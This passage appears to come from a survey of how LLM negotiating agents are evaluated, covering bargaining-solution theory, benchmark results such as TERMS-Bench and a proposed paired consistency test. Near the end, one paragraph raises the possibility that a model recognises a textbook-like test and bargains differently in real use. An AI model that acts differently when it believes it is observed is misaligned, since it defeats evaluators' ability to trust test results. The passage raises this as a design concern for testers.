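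These effects can distort a test of the option set when adding an option also moves the others. In the Jev study, the label similar to B shifted the odds by 0.10 nats when it came last and by 0.18 when it came first. A tester who always put new options first would have attributed the whole 0.18 to the option itself, although part of it depended on the option's position.

### From one chooser to a negotiation

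In all these experiments, one chooser picks from a list that somebody else wrote. A negotiating agent makes similar choices, such as whether to accept an offer or which of three contracts to propose, so its odds of picking a given option probably depend on the list too. How much that matters depends on the other party in the negotiation.

Suppose a buyer's agent faces an offer of 106, which it accepts with probability 0.70 and otherwise counters with 105. Adding an irrelevant option to its list then shifts its log-odds of accepting by 0.3 in either direction. If the seller's agent would agree to 105, the average price changes by less than 0.07. If the seller's agent would instead end the negotiation, the same shift changes the chance of a sale by 6 or 7 percentage points. An experiment that tests the buyer's agent alone can't distinguish these cases. An observer also can't infer from the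 agreement whether either agent's preferences depend on the option set, because fallback bargaining can produce an attraction effect even when both agents' rankings stay fixed.

A price of 105 is better for a buyer than 106 when nothing else differs, and position had no effect on models' choices in that situation. Contracts that trade price against delivery time or warranty are closer to the cases where position decided 14 to 42 per cent of choices. If option-set dependence follows the same pattern, which nobody has yet established, two agents negotiating only over price could look perfectly consistent and still be unreliable once the contract has several terms.

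## Testing a negotiating agent for consistency

Developers usually score negotiating agents by the share of talks that end in a deal and by the profit those deals bring. Neither score can reveal an inconsistency. Suppose two copies of one agent always agree on a price of 105. Two copies of another agent agree on 107 when every price is allowed, but on 103 when the marketplace bans prices below 102. If the two situations are equally common, both agents close every deal and earn the seller an average of 5. Yet the second pair lowers the price when the buyer loses some of his best deals, which violates the twisting condition. A tester can detect this violation only by comparing negotiations that differ in a known way.

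Bargainers can also reach similar totals in different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave language models the same starting positions. In the game of medium difficulty, people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible gain and the models up to 62 per cent. But GPT-4o proposed cautious trades that other copies usually accepted, while people proposed trades that looked fairer and were refused more often.

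A low deal rate doesn't prove a fault either. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem. Under this theorem, when each side's limit is private, no trading procedure can capture every possible gain while also giving the parties a reason to be honest, leaving neither worse off and running without a subsidy.

### Two language models at one table

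Most evaluations have one language model negotiate with another. *PieArena* (2026), for example, pairs copies of the same model to measure how much value they create together, and pairs different models to rank them. This works for ranking, but a consistency test also has to identify why an outcome changed. That is hard with two models, because a change such as a price floor affects both at once, and each then reacts to the other.

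A negotiating agent's test results depend heavily on its counterpart. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from three providers. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. When the providers' best models negotiated with each other, swapping the buyer and seller moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Google's model took 67 per cent of the surplus as a buyer in these matches, but a tester can't tell from that figure alone whether it bought well or its opponents sold badly.

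### A counterpart with known behaviour

One remedy is to replace the opposing model with a program. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. The agent under test negotiates a single price with the program, as either buyer or seller. The program has a private limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The evaluator knows all three, but the agent has to infer them from prices and messages.

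The program follows the same rules whichever agent it faces:

1. It never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within the limit, its chance of accepting depends on how good the offer is, how urgently it wants a deal, how near the deadline is and how the agent has been conceding.
2. If it makes a new offer, it moves a fraction of the way from its last price to its limit, plus some random noise. A seller with a limit of 100 that last asked for 110 and concedes a fifth of the distance will ask for about 108, then about 106.40. Urgency raises the fraction and an aggressive stance lowers it.
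3. A language model, GPT-5.2, puts the decision into words. It cannot change the price or the decision.

The benchmark's six versions of the program differ in how strongly they react to the agent, whether their language reveals their stance, and how noisy or hostile they are. Zhang and colleagues tested each version in three situations: ordinary bargaining, bargaining with a more urgent counterpart, and talks where no price suits both sides. They also varied who bought and who spoke first, and ran 25 episodes of each combination, or 1,800 for each of 13 language models. All the models faced the same limits, stances and random draws.

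The main measure is surplus efficiency, the agent's average share of the gap between the two parties' price limits, counting a failed negotiation as zero. It equals the deal rate multiplied by the average share in completed deals. Other measures record whether the agent makes deals that should not happen, how well it guesses the counterpart's private facts, and whether it breaks rules such as its own price limit.

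| Agent | Deals reached when a deal was possible | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| Program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 |

Doubao has the highest deal rate of any language model but gets a much smaller share of the surplus than Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who looked only at deal rate would have wrongly ranked Doubao higher.

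Because the program is fixed, Zhang and colleagues can also rerun the same episodes and change only what the agent knows. They first gave agents the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the counterpart's private facts, then the facts themselves. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved even when it knew all the facts, so its weakness was in how it acted on information. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the probabilities but matched the benchmark's reference strategy when given the facts.

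All 13 models got less surplus when the program's messages gave honest clues to its stance than when the messages were uninformative. The loss ranged from 0.009 to 0.063, and the confidence interval excluded zero for nine models. The extra information should have helped, or at least done no harm. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly words led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made them brittle. The loss shrank when they replaced the invented prices with price histories of real Amazon products.

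TERMS-Bench does not test how an agent responds to a change in the feasible set. In its main experiments, failure to agree is worth zero to both sides, and no episode removes a deal that the parties would not have chosen. A commercial extension gives agents an outside option, but it measures the profit they earn, not how the agreed price responds to that option. Still, such a test needs a counterpart like the benchmark's program.

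### Openings, wording and displays

Other recent studies measure influences that would not change a bargaining solution. The one they measure most often is the opening price, which changes neither the possible deals nor what happens if the parties fail to agree.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour, and the researchers gave each side random weights for how much it cared about each term. They ran 100 trials in each of four conditions, which differed in who received a summary of the other side's priorities. In the 123 trials involving a saloon car, the first price proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the weights buyer and seller put on price predicted it only weakly.

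This doesn't prove that the opening caused the result, because the agents chose their own openings, and whatever led a seller to open high could also have led it to hold out. The paper shows the pattern in a graph but doesn't report coefficients. When limits are private, an opening may also carry real information about what the other side will accept. A cleaner test would assign the opening at random.

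*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports that early offers explain most of the variation in the final price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tried two initial prices for a camera, $550 and $520, and varied who spoke first. The average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer. In one negotiation, a buyer's agent lowered its offer from $480 to $475 and then $450, but returned to $480 before agreeing, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed standard.

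A model can also lean towards one side. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a house sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Human pairs settled at a median of $230,000. Over 100 negotiations between copies of the same model, the median was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the particular leanings are probably out of date.

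Their second experiment comes closer to testing the disagreement point. The researchers told some sellers that demand was high and there was no hurry, and others that they were desperate to sell in a recession. When the prompts left out details of the house, each of the four models had the same median price whether the seller was strong or weak. When the prompts included those details, three still showed no difference. The fourth, o4-mini, settled at a lower price when the seller was strong ($226,300) than when she was weak ($235,000).

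That last result looks perverse, because a better outside option should not make a seller worse off. But the prompts described each seller's position only in words, and both sellers had the same minimum of $225,000, so an agent had some reason to treat the minimum as the seller's full position and ignore the rest. The prompts for strong and weak buyers also gave $225,000 as the target price, which may explain why so many negotiations ended at that price.

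The channel of communication can also affect the outcome. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. The contracts and payoffs were the same, so the shift must have come from the agents' use of language.

In Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, a language model played three representatives, each bargaining for its own group, and one of them chose the plan that went to a vote. In 12 games the groups' interests conflicted, and each of these was played under two message conditions, giving 24 proposals for each voting rule. GPT-4.1 passed 15 of the 24 under majority rule, all of which left one group worse off. When the vote had to be unanimous, it passed 2 of the 24, and both benefited every group. An agent ought to respond to the voting rule, because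 under majority rule two groups can impose a loss on the third.

Ali then kept the unanimity rule and changed only what the proposer saw. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second group asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second group voted no, so all three got their fallback points. Another available plan, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have given the proposer more than the requested plan and every group more than the fallback.

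In 60 such games, two copies of a Qwen model received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the proposal needed three votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 without these counts to 31 with them, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval 18.8 to 58.5). The result differed in 27 games, of which 26 succeeded only with the counts and one only without them.

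The proposer could have worked out the counts from the table of payoffs, so a reliable agent would not have needed them. Even 31 out of 60 is a modest result, because two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone and a proposer picking at random would have offered one of them half the time.

### A paired test

Ali's design, in which two copies of an agent face the same game with one difference, also works for testing the feasible set. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes it as checking how an output should change when the input changes in a known way, instead of whether a single output is correct. This is useful here because the right price can't be determined without first choosing a bargaining solution.

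The test can use the seller with a cost of 100 and the buyer with a value of 110. Both agents know these figures and see a list of contracts at whole-number prices. Before the test, the agents should show that they will refuse a loss, since the predictions depend on this. In Liang and Xu's study, the smallest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the best models never did.

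The steps are:

1. Run the base negotiation with every price from 100 to 110. All four rules in the table below pick 105.
2. Remove 102 and 108. The best result for each side is unchanged, and the removals are balanced, so every rule still picks 105. Any systematic shift here is a fault under all four.
3. Remove 101 to 104 but keep 100. The ideal point is again unchanged, but fallback bargaining now has more prices above 105 than below it.
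4. Remove every price below 105, including 100. This is the price floor, which changes the ideal point.
5. Restore the full list and add a contract that is worse for both sides than an existing one, such as a price of 106 with a fee of 0.50 that each side pays to a third party.
6. Replace that contract with a clone, the 106 contract in different words.
7. Remove the clone and give the seller a firm offer of 104 from another buyer.

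The table shows how far each rule moves the price from 105.

| Change | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 102 and 108 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove 101 to 104, keep 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Remove everything below 105 | 0 | +1.67 | 0 | +2 or +3 |
| Add 106 with a fee for both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or +1 |
| Add a clone of 106 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the seller an outside offer of 104 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

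The shift of 1.67 applies if the agents can use lotteries. If they can't, 106 and 107 tie under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The last row's result for fallback bargaining applies if the parties first strike out prices the seller would now refuse. The prediction for the clone applies if both agents recognise it as a copy.

The first row works even without lotteries. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) notes that characterisations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for non-convex sets have replaced monotonicity with the weak form of IIA that this solution shares with the Nash solution.

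The test includes the outside offer to catch agents that ignore everything, such as a pair that always says 105. That pair would seem to follow Nash perfectly in the first five rows, but in the last row every rule requires a higher price. It would also be useful to test a price floor of 104 as a separate condition. The floor leaves the same acceptable prices as the outside offer, from 104 to 110, but doesn't improve the seller's position if the talks fail, so the Nash price is 105 instead of 107. Agents that reach 107 in both cases may be taking the midpoint of the permitted prices regardless of why the range is narrower.

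The tester should compare how far prices shift when the floor is added, rather than require a base price of 105. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two parties split a pie and one of them values its share at the square root of its size. The other party gets two thirds of the pie under the Nash solution and about 62 per cent under Kalai-Smorodinsky. If the buyer's agent values gains this way, the base price is 106.67 under Nash and 106.18 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Ordinary agents using Kalai-Smorodinsky with the floor also reach 106.67, so a tester who saw only one price could easily confuse the two rules. Adding the floor still leaves the Nash price unchanged but raises the Kalai-Smorodinsky price by 1.14.

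These predictions are for two agents that follow the same rule, so the natural first test is to run two copies of one agent and measure how much the price shifts. To help find which side caused the shift, the tester then replaces each copy in turn with a program like the one in TERMS-Bench. Suppose the program plays the buyer and accepts any price up to 106, with or without the floor. If the price still changes, the seller's agent is the cause. The table doesn't apply to this second test, since the program doesn't follow any of the four rules.

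As of October 2026, a search of the preprint server arXiv had found no study that runs such a test on negotiating agents. The closest work is Rajput and colleagues' test of whether the classifier Jev keeps its odds fixed when the option set changes. They had found no earlier direct measurement of this in a dedicated decision model. However, Jev chooses alone, without a counterpart. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also tests single choices, and reports that IIA was the weakest of its six checks because adding an inferior option routinely changed the odds between the original ones.

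*Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change* (Urmi, 2026) comes close to the test in the last row of the table. One party's outside alternative changed partway through a six-round chat negotiation, and the talks became less cooperative and more positional. Urmi designed the study to evaluate AI coaching for negotiators, and its main results concern tactics, not whether the price moved by the right amount.

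### How many negotiations to run

Language models vary from run to run, so the tester needs many negotiations in each condition. Suppose the final price has a standard deviation of 2 and the tester runs 200 negotiations with the floor and 200 without. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(2²/200 + 2²/200) = 0.2.

A 95 per cent interval then extends about 0.39 on either side of the measured shift. If the price rises by 1.60, the interval runs from 1.21 to 1.99, which includes the Kalai-Smorodinsky prediction and excludes zero. If the price rises by 0.10, the interval runs from −0.29 to 0.49. This rules out the Kalai-Smorodinsky and fallback bargaining predictions, but a small violation of IIA remains possible.

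A standard deviation of 2 is probably cautious. In Shah and colleagues' basic experiment, the middle half of each model's prices fell within a band $1,400 to $2,000 wide, depending on the model, out of a $10,000 range. If prices followed a bell curve, that would correspond to a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 in the example here.

Smaller shifts take many more runs to detect. The tester would need about 1,000 negotiations per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true shift of 0.25. If the tester runs all six comparisons, there is about a one in four chance that at least one shows a shift when none exists, assuming the usual 5 per cent threshold and independent tests. Requiring a measured shift of at least 0.53, instead of 0.39, reduces that risk to about 5 per cent.

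Pairing can make the test more precise. The tester can use 200 items with different costs and values, rescale the prices, and negotiate over each item both with and without the floor. If the two prices for an item have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.2 to about 0.14. Using the same random seed may help, but the conversations will still diverge as soon as one agent makes a different offer.

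Opposite shifts can also cancel out in an average. If the floor raises the price by 2 for half the items and lowers it by 2 for the rest, the average shift is zero. A tester who runs each condition twice on every item can use the squared excess, the measure that separated real shifts from noise in the Jev study.

The tester should report the deal rate alongside the average price, because failed negotiations can change that average even if the remaining deals close at the same prices as before. For example, if every negotiation that would have ended at 108 fails with the floor, the average price of completed deals falls. The tester should also compare the parties' average gains, counting each failure as no gain.

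### What else could move the price

The agents may infer something from the fact that certain prices are banned. The tester should therefore show them the full list of prices first and say that a random draw decided which ones to ban.

But even an uninformative floor adds a new number to the prompt, and the studies of opening offers suggest that agents may move towards it. The tester could add a condition in which the marketplace announces that it considered a minimum price of 105 but did not adopt it. If this announcement moves the price as much as the real floor does, the agents are reacting to the number. An agent that follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution should respond only to the real floor.

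The counterpart can react as well, sometimes even when it is a program. In TERMS-Bench, the program scores an offer by dividing the offer's distance from the program's limit by the width of the permitted price range. Suppose the range is 90 to 120 and the program is a buyer with a limit of 110. An offer of 106 scores 4/30, or about 0.13. If the tester introduces a floor of 105 by narrowing the range, the same offer scores 4/15, or about 0.27, and the program becomes more likely to accept it. The tester might then attribute the change in price to the agent. To avoid this, the program should keep using the original range.

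Freezing the conversation prevents the counterpart from reacting. *Mind or Message?* (2026) records complete negotiations between models, then changes one factor at a time and asks an agent again what it believes about its partner. Since the transcript is the same, the agent can't have learned anything new from the partner. A tester could similarly stop a negotiation when the seller offers 106 and ask the buyer's agent for its next move, once with 102 and 108 on the list and once without them. This isolates one agent's response, but a difference in one move may disappear or grow by the end of the talks.

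An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. A cost of 100, a value of 110 and a list of round numbers look like a textbook exercise, and a model trained on such exercises may answer 105 and then bargain differently over a real purchase. Seeing several versions in one session would make the purpose even more obvious. The tester should start a new session for each negotiation, vary the product and the figures, and hide the change among ordinary contract terms.

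When Zhang and colleagues moved from invented prices to a catalogue of 831 Amazon products, the eleven models they retested ranked in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. This suggests that bargaining skill carries over from one setting to the other, but both settings were simulated. A developer with access to real transactions could check further by finding cases where a marketplace changed its permitted prices for reasons unrelated to the items on sale, then comparing the agreements made just before and after the change.
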